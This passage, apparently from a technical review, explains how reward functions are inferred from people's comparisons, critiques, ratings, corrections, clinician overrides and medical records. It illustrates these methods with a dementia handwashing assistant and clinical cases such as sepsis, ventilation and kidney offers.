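| Wait, person does not | 0 | −76 | 6 |

Someone who judges by total reward prefers both waiting clips, even if the person is left standing there. Someone who judges by regret prefers both prompting clips, even if the prompt fails, and someone who judges by results prefers the two clips in which the person carries on. A program designed around the wrong criterion will draw the wrong conclusion from a sensible answer.

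### Which account fits people's judgements

Knox and colleagues used a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid to test total reward against regret. A van loses a dollar or two for each move, gains $50 at its destination and loses $50 if it hits a sheep. Participants recruited online learned these amounts, practised driving the van, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

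The regret model predicted the answers better than the total-reward model. The average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual answer was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for a coin toss. These correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50%, so neither model predicted individual answers well. Reward functions fitted with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when there were few answers to learn from, but both models succeeded with large sets of answers.

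Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward function with the right optimal policies, while comparisons based on total reward may not. Suppose each step loses 1 point until a task is finished, so finishing quickly is best. Adding 2 points to every step makes each step gain 1 point instead, and the best policy may then be never to finish. But people who compare clips of equal length by total reward would give the same answers as before, because both clips gain the same amount. A handwashing assistant that learned from these comparisons might keep someone at the sink indefinitely.

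A weakness of the regret account is that it assumes people can recognise the best decision. A caregiver who overestimates how often waiting works will judge a well-timed prompt to be worse than waiting, so the answer again mixes preferences with beliefs about the patient. *SP3O* assumes only that people understand what the policy in the clip tends to lead to. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), people add the rewards so far to those they expect to come next, and a program can infer their goals even if those expectations are wrong. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the regret account to language models, where people may judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by where it seems to be heading.

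If people judge by regret but the program assumes they judge by total reward, it learns how far each action falls short of the best one and treats that shortfall as an immediate reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this error. At the sink, the program would give prompting a reward of 0 and waiting a reward of −6. Those numbers are right when the prompt uses the caregiver's voice. With the recorded voice from the previous section, which works only 72% of the time, waiting is better by 2 points, but an assistant with these rewards would still prompt.

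Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues looked for ways to make people's answers fit whichever model the program assumes. In one experiment with the delivery game, 39 people saw each clip's total reward on the screen, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. Each display moved answers towards the corresponding model. Designers couldn't use such displays in practice, because calculating total reward or regret requires the reward function they are trying to learn.

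Teaching people how to judge also worked, in groups of ten, as long as they stayed with the same game. In a new game, training in total reward still had an effect but training in regret did not, possibly because it had tired the participants. Rewording the question influenced answers in some settings. The experimenters had taught these participants their reward function, so the results can't show whether training would change a caregiver's own preferences.

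Designers can avoid part of the dispute by showing complete sessions. If two sessions start in the same state and chance plays no part, total reward and regret always rank them the same way. However, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that showing complete sessions makes it harder to tell which step was responsible for the preference. Chance does play a part in handwashing, so designers should also specify whether they are asking which session turned out better or in which session the assistant made better decisions, because the answers can differ.

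### Comparisons made by patients and device users

Health economists have long asked patients to compare summaries. In a *discrete choice experiment*, people choose repeatedly between hypothetical treatments or services that differ in features such as effectiveness, side effects and waiting time. An analyst then estimates a weight for each feature, usually with a version of the logistic model. In an experiment about the prompting assistant, people might accept three more prompts per session if the chance of finishing unaided rose by 12 percentage points. If completion is worth 100, this implies that c is 4.

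*How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?* (Quaife and colleagues, 2018) reviewed studies that compared the predictions of these experiments with what people chose when the options were real. It found only eight, six of which had enough data to combine. Across those six, the experiments correctly predicted the choices of 88% of the people who took up a product or service, but only 34% of those who did not. If half of a population would take something up, experiments with these error rates would predict that 77% would.

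One likely reason is that saying yes to a hypothetical service doesn't commit people to anything. The exaggeration may matter less when designers compare two versions of the same assistant, since it could affect both equally, but it would matter a great deal if they wanted to know whether people would use the assistant at all.

People who use a device can compare settings they have just tried. In *Perception-Based Personalization of Hearing Aids Using Gaussian Processes and Active Learning* (2015), Nielsen, Nielsen and Larsen adjusted hearing aids for ten people with hearing loss by having them listen to pairs of settings and say which they preferred. Ten to twenty comparisons, taking five to ten minutes, were enough to adjust up to four parameters. The participants significantly preferred the result to their initial setting.

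Lee, Shetty and colleagues (2023) did something similar for walking in *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons using sample efficient active learning*. Their exoskeleton, a powered frame that assists a person's movements, had four adjustable parameters. A program proposed settings, which the wearer tried and chose between. The preferred settings stabilised after about 43 comparisons, and on average wearers preferred them to random settings 88% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the hearing-aid users' preference for their chosen settings over a professional's starting point, because random settings are easy to improve on.

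Both methods need few questions because each answer gives information about many settings. The hearing-aid program assumes that people like similar settings about equally, and the exoskeleton program had already learned from earlier users' preferences. Neither program has to separate reward from value or predict what a setting will lead to, because the user experiences the result within seconds.

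A prompting assistant is harder to tune this way because a session lasts minutes, its outcome depends partly on luck, and someone with dementia may not remember the first session by the end of the second. Short comparisons could still settle some details, such as which of two voices the person prefers.

### Comparisons drawn from clinical notes

Hospitals hold many thousands of written accounts of how treatment went, and a program can turn these into comparisons without asking anyone questions. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) tried this for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*. Doctors treating sepsis must repeatedly decide how much fluid and how much of the drugs that raise blood pressure to give.

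The data covered 25,370 intensive-care stays at a hospital in Boston. A language model read each discharge summary and scored the patient's course from 1 to 5:

| Score | Course of the illness |
|---|---|
| 1 | Death after a rapid or possibly avoidable decline |
| 2 | Death after a long or largely irreversible decline |
| 3 | Survival with severe lasting complications or close to death |
| 4 | Survival with partial recovery |
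| 5 | Survival with good recovery |

A program then paired patients with different scores and treated the higher-scoring course as the preferred one. It used a variant of the Bradley–Terry model to fit a reward for each four-hour period. It gave more weight to pairs with a large difference in score and to summaries that contained more information about sepsis.

The fitted reward reflected recovery better than a reward based only on survival. Its correlation with days alive without organ support was 0.48, compared with 0.38 for the survival-based reward, although its correlation with survival was slightly weaker. Patients whose doctors' treatment was closer to the learned policy's recommendations also tended to recover faster and receive less treatment. This pattern also appeared, more weakly, among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam.

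This does not show that the policy would help anyone. Tan and colleagues adjusted for several measures of severity, but doctors may have departed from the policy because a patient was sicker in ways the data do not record. The link with less treatment may also be partly automatic, because if a policy usually recommends low doses, the patients whose treatment differs from it will mostly be those who received high doses.

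Doctors wrote the summaries in this study to document each patient's care. A language model scored them one at a time and a program then formed the pairs, so no patient, relative or doctor compared two courses of treatment. Three clinicians checked 150 of the summaries and agreed with the model about as closely as with one another. But they used the same five categories as the model, so their agreement shows that the model applied the scale properly but doesn't show whether the scale is right.

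Tan and colleagues, who wrote the model's instructions, chose the order of the categories. They ranked survival with permanent dependence on a ventilator above every kind of death, and a sudden death below a prolonged one. Some patients would disagree with both rankings. In the British EQ-5D-5L values, the public rated the worst health state as worse than being dead. The fitted reward therefore combines doctors' descriptions with the researchers' view of what makes one course better than another. Using more notes would only make the estimate of that combination more precise.

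## Turning critiques of a policy into a reward function

A comparison shows which of two courses of events someone prefers, while a critique also shows where a course went wrong. Boger and colleagues hoped to revise COACH's rewards until its policy agreed with caregivers' criticisms, but they did not explain how to turn a criticism into a number. Someone who objects to an action implies that another action would have been better in that situation. The model of events already predicts what each action would lead to, so only the weights are unknown, and the objection becomes an inequality in them.

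### The procedure, with three remarks

1. *Compute* the best policy for a provisional reward function.
2. *Show* it in situations where the reward functions still thought possible call for different actions.
3. *Collect* remarks. Note the moment each one refers to and what the critic would have done instead.
4. *Sort* the remarks into those about the reward, the model of events and the presentation.
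5. *Convert* each remark about the reward into an inequality.
6. *Refit* the reward function to all the inequalities, recompute the policy and show it again.

A critique helps estimate c only if the right decision in that situation depends on c. If a prompt raises the chance of unaided completion by 15 percentage points, for example, prompting is right for any c up to 10, so a critique of that moment wouldn't help. Pausing the recording before the outcome appears also helps, because critics who see the outcome may judge the decision by how it turned out.

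Suppose the designers of the prompting assistant start with h = 10 and c = 2. The assistant then prompts whenever a prompt adds more than two percentage points to the chance of unaided completion. The designers show its behaviour to a caregiver whose judgements match the person's true values, h = 60 and c = 4. At one point the person hesitates over the soap, the assistant prompts, and the caregiver says, "It should have waited here." The value of waiting must therefore be at least that of prompting:

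Q(wait) ≥ Q(prompt)

Let p be the chance of unaided completion if the assistant waits. According to the model, a prompt raises this chance by 0.035, and nothing else differs between the two options:

100p ≥ 100(p + 0.035) − c, so c ≥ 3.5

The chance p cancels, so only the gain from prompting matters. The remark leaves c between 3.5 and 10. If the designers move c to the middle of that range, 6.75, the assistant becomes more patient and waits even where a prompt would add 0.05. In one such situation the caregiver says that it should have prompted, which implies

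100(p + 0.05) − c ≥ 100p, so c ≤ 5

The two remarks bracket the true value of 4, and the new midpoint is 4.25. With h still at 10, "Wait first" is now the best of the three policies.

But neither remark concerns handovers, so h = 10 is still a guess. The designers need to show a moment when calling the caregiver is a serious option. Suppose several prompts have failed, and carrying on would take two more prompts and succeed 40% of the time. Carrying on is worth 40 − 2c, or 31.5 with the current weights, which is more than h = 10, so the assistant carries on. The caregiver says, "It should have called me by now," so h ≥ 40 − 2c. Since c is at most 5, h is at least 30. For every remaining combination of h and c, "Hand over early" beats "Wait first" by at least 3.5 points and "Prompt often" by at least 4.

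The maximum regret is now zero, so the designers can stop if they only need to choose among these three policies. To settle finer details, such as the exact timing of prompts, they could continue until new situations produce only remarks that the inequalities already imply. Silence is a less reliable sign that they can stop, because a tired or polite critic also stops objecting. Designers can test for this by including an obviously bad step and checking whether the critic points it out.

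Some remarks don't fit the three categories. Caregivers who watched the films of COACH disliked that it didn't respond when the man asked where the soap was. COACH couldn't hear him, so fixing this would require a microphone and a new kind of action.

### When remarks contradict each other

Suppose the caregiver says the assistant should have waited where a prompt adds five percentage points and prompted where it adds three. These remarks imply that c is at least 5 and at most 3, which is impossible.

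The designers can show the caregiver both moments again and ask how they differed. The caregiver may withdraw one of the remarks, or may explain that the unwelcome prompt was the fifth in the session and the missing one would have been the first. In the second case, the reward function needs to treat early and late prompts as separate events. The designers can satisfy both remarks by setting the penalty for an early prompt to at most 3 and the penalty for a late one to at least 5.

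If nothing explains the contradiction, the designers can treat the remarks as noisy and use softmax choice to find the value of c that makes the pair most probable. Here that value is 4, halfway between the two limits, whatever the noise scale. They should try the other explanations first, because a single value of 4 would be wrong for both kinds of prompt if the caregiver minds late prompts more.

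### A model error that passes for a preference

The inequality c ≥ 3.5 depends on the figure of 0.035. If the prompt really raised the chance of completion by 0.02, and the caregiver knew this from experience, the same remark would support only c ≥ 2, and someone with c = 2.5 could have made it. The designers could not tell this from the remark, so they would wrongly rule that value out and prefer "Wait first" to "Prompt often". That choice would lose this person 2.5 points per session.

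Strictly, the inequality should use the critic's own estimate of the gain, even if it is wrong, because the remark depends on what the critic expects to happen. Designers can ask, "Out of a hundred people at this point, how many more would finish if we prompted them?" If the caregiver answers two, the designers should write c ≥ 2 and use recordings to find out whether the true figure is 0.02 or 0.035.

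They also need to know what the critic expects the assistant to do next. If the assistant would have waited five seconds and then prompted anyway, waiting would not reduce the number of prompts. "It should have waited" may then mean only that the prompt came too soon, in which case it can't be used to infer the penalty for prompts in general.

### Marking good and bad stretches

Critics may find it easier to mark parts of a recording as good or bad than to suggest alternatives. In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, Cui and Niekum (2018) have a robot propose a course of action, which the user divides into segments and labels good or bad. The method adapts Ramachandran and Amir's response model. Given a reward function, the probability that the user labels an action good is the action's softmax choice probability, with a confidence factor α in place of 1/σ. The probability of a bad label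 is one minus that.

A program draws many reward functions that fit the labels so far and works out the best course of action for each. It predicts how the user would label each course, estimates how much those labels would change the probabilities it assigns to reward functions, and shows the user the course with the largest expected change. Because each course comes from a single reward function, the robot appears to be pursuing a goal, which makes its behaviour easier to judge than a series of moves chosen one at a time for how informative each is.

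Cui and Niekum tested this on 100 random grids of 64 squares, using courses of eight steps. On average, two cuts were enough to label all eight steps. They compared critiques with a method that learns from demonstrations of the best action in the most uncertain states. In the most complex grids, this rival method learned faster per round, but critiques led to better policies for the same effort if one cut and one demonstrated action count as equal work. That measure favours critiques because it leaves out the effort of watching and judging eight steps.

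Cui and Niekum's labels came from a program that knew the true rewards, not from people. The program called an action good only if no other action was better, but real critics may be more lenient. With c = 4, a prompt that adds 3.5 percentage points is only half a point worse than waiting, and a caregiver might well call it good. Under the strict reading, that label would mean c ≤ 3.5, which is false. Cui and Niekum also tested random errors and found that a lower α improved the results when 40% of the labels were wrong. But lenient labels would all err in the same direction, so lowering α would not remove the bias.

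In *Reinforcement Learning Via Practice and Critique Advice*, Judah, Roy and colleagues (2010) had ten people teach a program to control five soldiers against five enemies in a strategy game. Users could pause a battle, scroll back and forth through it, and mark any available action as good or bad. The researchers assumed that each user had a set of acceptable actions in each situation and didn't mind which of them the program took. They gave each unmarked action a 50% chance of belonging to that set, so leaving an action unmarked counted as neither approval nor disapproval.

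The program could also practise by itself, scoring points for damage inflicted and losing them for damage received. After 500 battles of practice alone, it was still losing on one map and only narrowly winning on the other. In a later simulation using four users' recorded critiques, 33 to 115 labels plus 100 practice battles produced a winning policy every time.

The results were less good in the live sessions. Users had 30 minutes with a version that learned only from critiques and 60 minutes with one that also practised. Nine of the ten reached a comfortable winning margin with critiques alone, but only six did with the combined version. Users had to wait while it practised, and they gave it about half as many labels. Sometimes the new policy did not seem to reflect their critiques, which frustrated them. Designers who ask caregivers for critiques over several rounds should therefore show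 them what has changed, and explain why any critique led to no change.

Judah and colleagues adjust the policy directly without inferring a reward function, because the game already has one. Designers of a care assistant don't have one. They could convert the same labels into inequalities, but a "bad" label implies only that some other action was better, so a critique that identifies that action, such as "it should have waited", is more informative.

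### Praise is not reward

A further problem with labels such as "good" and "bad" is that people judge an action against what they have come to expect. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people recruited online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After every move, participants rated the dog on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

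The researchers programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. In the first two rounds, some participants saw a bad dog that walked straight across the green squares, some saw an alright dog that took a long way round, and some saw a good dog that took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the long way round. The table gives the average rating for the dog's first step in that round.

| Earlier behaviour | Average rating of the same step | Prediction if people rate improvement |
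|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | Positive |
| Alright | −18.3 | Zero |
| Good | −10.8 | Negative |

People who had seen worse behaviour praised the same step that others criticized. A program that treated these ratings as rewards would learn a different reward function from each of the three groups, even though they all had the same instructions.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people rate an action's *advantage*, which is how much better it is than the current policy:

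A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose a well-timed prompt at the sink is worth 76, waiting is worth 70 and a prompt for the wrong step is worth 50. If the assistant has been giving the wrong prompt, waiting has an advantage of 20. If it has been giving the well-timed prompt, waiting has an advantage of −6. Once the assistant always takes the best action, that action's advantage is zero, which would explain why trainers give less praise as a learner improves.

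The experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. A dog that repeats its usual behaviour has an advantage of zero, yet participants who had seen the alright dog twice gave it the lowest average rating. They may have been comparing its behaviour with the best route or losing patience. Only the group that had seen the bad dog differed significantly from the others.

In one experiment, a robot abandoned a correct behaviour because its learning program treated praise as a fixed property of an action. A trainer rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still in front of a ball. When the robot later stayed still again, correctly, the trainer rewarded it only once. The program, an earlier method called TAMER, lowered its estimate of the value of staying because this reward was weaker, and the robot drove off. MacGlashan and colleagues' own algorithm avoids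 the problem because any praise makes the praised action more likely. One of the researchers used it to teach the robot five behaviours in under two minutes each.

That algorithm is also called COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, but it is unrelated to the handwashing assistant. It changes the policy directly, so it would not give designers values for h and c. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that it can learn poor policies whether trainers express rewards, the right policy or advantages. They proved that a modified version converges in all three cases.

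Designers who want a reward function would do better to ask critics what the assistant should have done instead. Unlike "well done", an answer such as "waiting would have been better than prompting" does not depend on how the assistant behaved earlier.

### Corrections and criticised examples

Some critics simply choose a different action. Kraske, Saksena and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation through Reward Model Reconciliation using POMDP Tree Search*, look for the smallest change to the weights that would justify the user's choice. If w holds the program's weights and w′ the new ones, they minimise

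Σ |w′ᵢ − wᵢ|, subject to Q(user's action) ≥ Q(program's action) under w′

In their example, a dispatcher has two people to repair heating and cooling systems at three locations. A fault left too long carries a penalty of 250 at location 1 and 125 at each of the others. All three have faults, and the program sends both people to location 1. A user proposes sending one of them to location 2 instead. The smallest change to the weights that makes this proposal at least as good as the program's plan cuts the weight on location 1 from 1 to 0.68 and barely changes the others. The program can then report that the user seems to give faults at location 1 only about 70% of the weight it gives them.

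Kraske and colleagues want to explain the program's goals to users rather than adopt the users' goals, although they note that the same calculation could update the weights. They invented the user's proposal and have not tested the method with people. A user could also agree with every penalty and still make that proposal, by assuming that one person is always enough to fix a fault. In their model a visit sometimes fails, so sending two people to the same place makes a repair more likely.

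The smallest change can also affect weights the critic never had in mind. With provisional values of 100 for unaided completion, 10 for a handover and 2 for a prompt, the designers could satisfy the remark that implied c ≥ 3.5 by raising the prompt penalty 75%, to 3.5, or by lowering the value of completion 43%, to 57. The second change is proportionally smaller, but it also makes a handover worth 17.5% of a completion instead of 10%, although the caregiver said nothing about handovers. Fixing completion at 100 prevents this. Even then, the smallest change only raises c to 3.5, where waiting and prompting are exactly tied, so it tends to understate how strongly the critic feels.

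Some recommendation systems for shopping or travel use a looser kind of correction called example critiquing. The system shows an example, such as a flat to rent, and the user replies "cheaper" or "like this, but closer to work". The reply shows what the user wants changed, but not how much of one thing they would give up for another. If a caregiver sees that "Prompt often" uses six prompts and asks for fewer, the designers learn only that c is above zero. They can learn more from a pairwise comparison after the critique, by offering "Wait first", which uses three prompts but has a completion rate ten percentage points lower. If the caregiver accepts it as an improvement, then 3c ≥ 10, so c is at least 3.3.

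*Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) tested similar remarks on a robot's movements. Ten users each taught the robot both by choosing between pairs of movements and by saying how a single movement should change. They rated the remarks above the comparisons on every survey question. But their ratings of the behaviour learned from remarks were lower after the tenth remark than after the fifth. One suggested explanation is that users were more lenient early on, when they had watched the robot only a few times. If so, designers should be wary of judging a critique method by users' satisfaction after a short session.

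### Remarks in ordinary language

Language models can now help interpret remarks. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines a spoken remark with a physical correction. In its main example, a driver steers a semi-autonomous car away from some traffic cones. The correction alone doesn't show whether the driver wants to avoid the cones, change lanes or stay close to a puddle. If the driver adds, "Stay away from the cones," a language model produces a list of the features the remark is about, a suggested change to each weight, and its confidence in each suggestion.

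For a single weight, their assumptions lead to the following update:

change = (d + m/v) / (1/u + 1/v)

The correction changes the feature by d, m is the language model's suggested change to the weight, and v is the uncertainty about that suggestion. The value of u controls how freely the weight can move, and is small for features not mentioned in the remark. Suppose the two features are distance from the cones and closeness to the puddle, and the correction increases both by 1. Without a remark, and with u = 1, both weights rise by 1. With the remark, the cone feature might have u = 1, m = 2 and v = 0.5, so its weight rises by about 1.7. The puddle feature might have u = 0.01 and no useful suggestion, so its weight rises by only 0.01. If the driver had only shouted "Stay away!", the language model would mark both features as relevant and assign more uncertainty to its suggestions, so the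 update would depend more on the correction.

In tests on simulated driving and robotic manipulation, this reduced the error in the learned weights by more than 70% compared with physical corrections alone and with simpler ways of combining the two. People who tried it also preferred the resulting behaviour. However, the size of the suggested change, m, comes from the language model. A caregiver who says "Stop nagging him" has not said whether c should be 3 or 8, and the language model may supply a value that seems typical. For a care assistant, it would be safer to use the language model to identify the moment and the alternative action, and to calculate the inequality from the model of events.

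A program can clarify a vague remark by comparing what the person did with what they would otherwise have done. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) does this for a robot arm learning to carry a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. A language model receives a demonstration, the words "Stay away", and the shortest path between the same two points. It then infers a fuller instruction that would explain why the two paths differ, such as "Stay away from the table". Another step identifies which parts of the situation matter for that instruction, and training penalises the reward function if its output changes with the other parts. The method performed up to 15% better than earlier language-based methods, with up to 4.7 times less data.

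The remarks in this study accompanied demonstrations, but the idea also applies to critiques of a policy. When a caregiver says "not yet" and holds up a hand, the assistant's own plan can take the place of the shortest path. If the assistant was about to play a prompt, the remark is probably about that prompt.

The reasons people give can be useful even when a verdict is available. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains language models to judge written replies. It rewards a model both for picking the reply people preferred and for making the same main points as human critics. For both models tested, this worked better than training on verdicts alone. For caregivers' judgements, a similar check could show whether a fitted reward function rejects a session for the reason the caregiver gave.

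Language models can also write the reward function. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes systems, such as Eureka (2024), that turn a verbal description into reward code and revise it based on a summary of the training. The survey lists three requirements: the feedback must compile, run and accurately reflect what the person meant. A computer can check the first two, but designers still have to show the resulting policy to the critic to check the third. There has been little work of this kind in medicine, and Tan and colleagues call clinical notes a largely unexplored source of preferences.

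### Clinicians who override a recommendation

Hospitals already collect something close to critiques. When a computer recommends a treatment and the doctor does something else, the record contains the situation, the rejected action and often the preferred one. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. Singh and colleagues want to learn from these overrides, which hospitals usually see as a sign that the alerts are poor or that doctors are tired of them.

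Their paper reports no data. It presents a framework that grew out of work with a system in use for chronic diseases, and the team plans to publish tests of the framework's predictions separately. The most useful part for other designers classifies overrides by what a program should change in response. The third column of the table applies this classification to a caregiver who steps in before the prompting assistant has finished.

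| Reason for the override | What should change | Example at the sink |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician knows something the system does not | Description of the situation | The person has a sore hand |
| The clinician disagrees, given the same information | Reward | The prompts are too frequent to be worth it |
| Lack of time, staff or equipment | Nothing; leave the override out | Lunch is about to start |
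| A local rule takes precedence | Description of the setting | The home requires staff to help this resident |
| The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to follow the advice | Estimate of the clinician's skill, and perhaps more support | A new caregiver doesn't trust the assistant |

Only genuine disagreement constrains h and c. Clinicians rarely record their reasons, so a program has to infer them from the chosen alternative, the clinician's past overrides and what colleagues do. Singh and colleagues suggest asking clinicians for a reason they can give in one or two clicks, since even ten seconds of extra work per recommendation would be too much.

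Singh and colleagues are most concerned about overrides that reflect a clinician's lack of skill rather than a preference. Suppose a system correctly recommends that family doctors start a certain heart failure drug, and 35 out of 50 clinicians refer the patient to a specialist because they have never started the drug themselves. A program that counts every override as a preference will rate the drug as a bad choice and stop recommending it. Singh and colleagues call this *suppression bias*. Acceptances can mislead too, since a clinician who accepts 95% of all recommendations may not be evaluating them.

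The proposed remedy weights each clinician's response by β₀ + β₁κ, where κ is the clinician's skill in that area, from 0 to 1. Whether this works depends on the two constants, which the paper does not estimate. Suppose the 35 clinicians who override the recommendation have a skill of 0.2 and the 15 who accept it have a skill of 1. If β₀ and β₁ are both 1, the overrides have a total weight of 42 and the acceptances 30, so the program still reaches the wrong conclusion. If β₁ is 4 instead, the totals are 63 and 75, and the program reaches the right conclusion.

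Estimating skill is also partly circular. The program rates clinicians as more skilled when its current reward function predicts their choices well, so a good clinician whose choices differ from its predictions for sound reasons loses influence. Singh and colleagues propose checking the fitted rewards against what later happened to patients. They acknowledge that this requires careful causal analysis, because patients whose doctors override a recommendation may differ from other patients.

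Any system that learns from critiques can also drop a good recommendation and receive no evidence that this was a mistake, because nobody can accept or override a recommendation it no longer makes. For example, if a prompting assistant learned never to hand over early, caregivers would see no early handovers and could not say that they liked them. Singh and colleagues recommend regularly bringing back discarded recommendations in test cases. The assistant's designers could film an early handover with an actor and include it in the next round of critiques.

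## Whose preferences the evidence shows

The caregiver who criticised the prompting assistant happened to want what the patient wanted. If she had valued a handover at 10 instead of 60, the designers would have inferred 10 by the same procedure, and they could not have told from the inequalities that the number was hers and not the patient's. Behaviour, comparisons and critiques all reveal the preferences of whoever produced them. In medicine that is usually a doctor or nurse, because hospitals record what staff do in far more detail than what patients want.

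### Rewards recovered from hospital records

Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, studied how intensive-care staff take patients off a ventilator and how much sedative they give before then. They used 707 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of patients at a Boston hospital, and left out patients who died or spent less than a day on the ventilator. At each ten-minute step, the model's options are ventilator on or off, combined with one of four levels of sedation.

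The reward function has seven components, which follow earlier work and a Philadelphia hospital's guidelines. Yu and colleagues fitted the weights with a version of Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method and scaled them to sum to 1.

| Component | Fitted weight |
|---|---|
| Pulse, breathing and blood acidity in a safe range | 0.26 |
| Sharp changes in those measurements (penalty) | 0.06 |
| Coming off the ventilator | 0.18 |
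| Staying off it | 0.12 |
| Being off it when oxygen measurements are outside the guidelines (penalty) | 0.08 |
| Each further period on the ventilator | 0.28 |
| Going back on it (penalty) | 0.02 |

Yu and colleagues conclude from the weights in their fitted reward function that doctors care most about stable vital signs and time spent on the ventilator. The evidence for those weights is thin, because very different weights predict the doctors' actions almost as well. On 141 admissions held back for testing, the fitted function predicted 53.9% of actions, and one that weighted all seven components equally predicted 53.5%.

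Both also matched more than 99% of decisions about the ventilator, but a program that always predicted "no change" could do about as well. The training admissions averaged about 500 steps each, so if that program was wrong once or twice per admission, it would be right 99.6% to 99.8% of the time.

Even the sign of the largest weight is uncertain. The text describes the component for further time on the ventilator as a cost, but the printed formula adds it instead of subtracting it. Taken literally, the formula would mean that doctors prefer to keep patients on ventilators longer.

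Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, made their result easier for a doctor to check. They studied how staff treat dangerously low blood pressure with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise it, in 16,502 patients from the same database. Intensive-care doctors had said they think of measurements as acceptable or worrying, so the program divided each of five measurements into low, medium and high. It assigned a noticeable reward or penalty to about 73 of the 243 possible combinations.

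This simple reward function predicted 64% of treatment decisions, compared with 71% for a more flexible one that nobody could interpret. An intensive-care doctor reviewed the simple one. He agreed that low blood pressure and low urine output were bad, and that the treatments aim to raise both. The program's threshold for low blood pressure, about 47, was lower than he expected, but it made sense to him because a doctor might act at 55 to avoid 47. He disagreed with some of the intermediate rewards, such as those that put creatinine, a measure of kidney function, ahead of blood pressure. These were also the rewards whose order changed when the researchers ran the program again.

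One doctor's approval is a modest test, and only of whether the rewards describe doctors. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez also point out that the "clinician" in their data is a mixture of many people, which can produce preferences that none of them has. If half the caregivers in a care home always wait first and the other half always hand over early, a program that treats them as one person will infer that this person finds the two policies equally good, even if every caregiver strongly prefers one of them. When c is 4, that means h = 24.

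More recent studies try to explain this variation. Benac and colleagues attribute it to information missing from the records, whereas other methods infer several decision-makers with different goals. The same records can support either explanation.

*Smart Imitator* (Perera, Liu and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that doctors are nearly always right. A rule based on clinical guidance first identifies decisions that did immediate harm when a better option was evident. The program then learns a good policy, a bad one and an equal mixture of the two, and fits a reward function to the ranking of the three. In records of 19,711 sepsis patients, the resulting treatment policy had an estimated death rate 19.6% below that of the best competing method. This estimate was calculated from past cases, and no patient was treated on the policy's recommendation. The fitted rewards also partly reflect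 the researchers' idea of good care, because their rule determines which decisions count as bad.

Even a perfect description of doctors' behaviour would not necessarily be something to copy. In *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*, Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024) apply inverse reinforcement learning to subgroups of sepsis patients to look for disparities in care. If doctors treat one group less intensively for no medical reason, a reward function fitted to that group will make the lighter treatment look like a goal, and a system that maximises it will continue the disparity.

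### What else goes into a doctor's decision

A nurse may keep a patient deeply sedated overnight because she believes it speeds recovery, because a hospital rule requires it, because there are too few staff to watch someone who is half awake, or because she fears blame if the patient pulls out a tube. The database records the same dose in every case, whether the patient dreaded being awake or wanted to talk to his family.

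Yu and colleagues first tried Abbeel and Ng's method, which matches event counts, but it did not converge. They attributed this to features such as length of stay and the number of times staff put a patient on the ventilator, which depend on shortages of intensive-care places and doctors' habits as well as the patient's condition. The Bayesian method did converge, but changing the fitting method cannot remove the influence of staffing and habit from the decisions.

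The list of components also limits what the weights can show. None of Yu and colleagues' seven components concerns pain, fear or the wish to be awake. If doctors had given great weight to these, the program would have had to attribute that weight to something else, such as a steady pulse.

Learning from overrides has the same limit. Singh and colleagues contrast their approach, in which clinicians teach the system, with earlier work in which the system learns from the records and treats a clinician's departure from its policy as an error. Both approaches learn from clinical judgement, so a system could agree with its doctors on every case and still give patients something they would not have chosen.

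### Kidney offers, which patients seldom see

A person waiting for a kidney may receive many offers, but in the United States the transplant centre usually decides whether to accept them. Refusals therefore may not show how patients weigh a doubtful kidney now against a better one later. *Association Between Declined Offers of Deceased Donor Kidney Allograft and Outcomes* found that centres had declined 84% of kidneys on behalf of at least one candidate before another candidate's centre accepted them. Centres gave concerns about the organ or donor as the reason for 92.6% of refusals (over eight million) and patient-related factors for 2.6%.

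The transplant team has 60 minutes to decide whether to accept a kidney, and often nobody tells the patient about the offer, even afterwards (Columbia University Irving Medical Center, *Many Who Die Waiting for Kidney Had Multiple Offers, New Study Finds*). Sometimes no doctor considers the offer either, because centres can set filters in advance that decline certain offers automatically (*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, 2026).

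Suppose a patient would accept any kidney with at least a 65% chance of lasting five years, but the centre refuses anything below 80%. An analyst who treats the centre's refusals as the patient's will infer that the patient's threshold is 80%, and would infer the same if the real threshold were 50%.

The transplant centre has its own interests. The IOTA Model, a US government payment scheme for kidney transplant hospitals, includes a measure of how long transplanted kidneys survive. The American Society of Nephrology (2026) discussed risk adjustment for that measure in its comments on the scheme. Unless the adjustment is very good, a hospital has a reason to refuse a doubtful kidney that a patient facing years of dialysis would accept.

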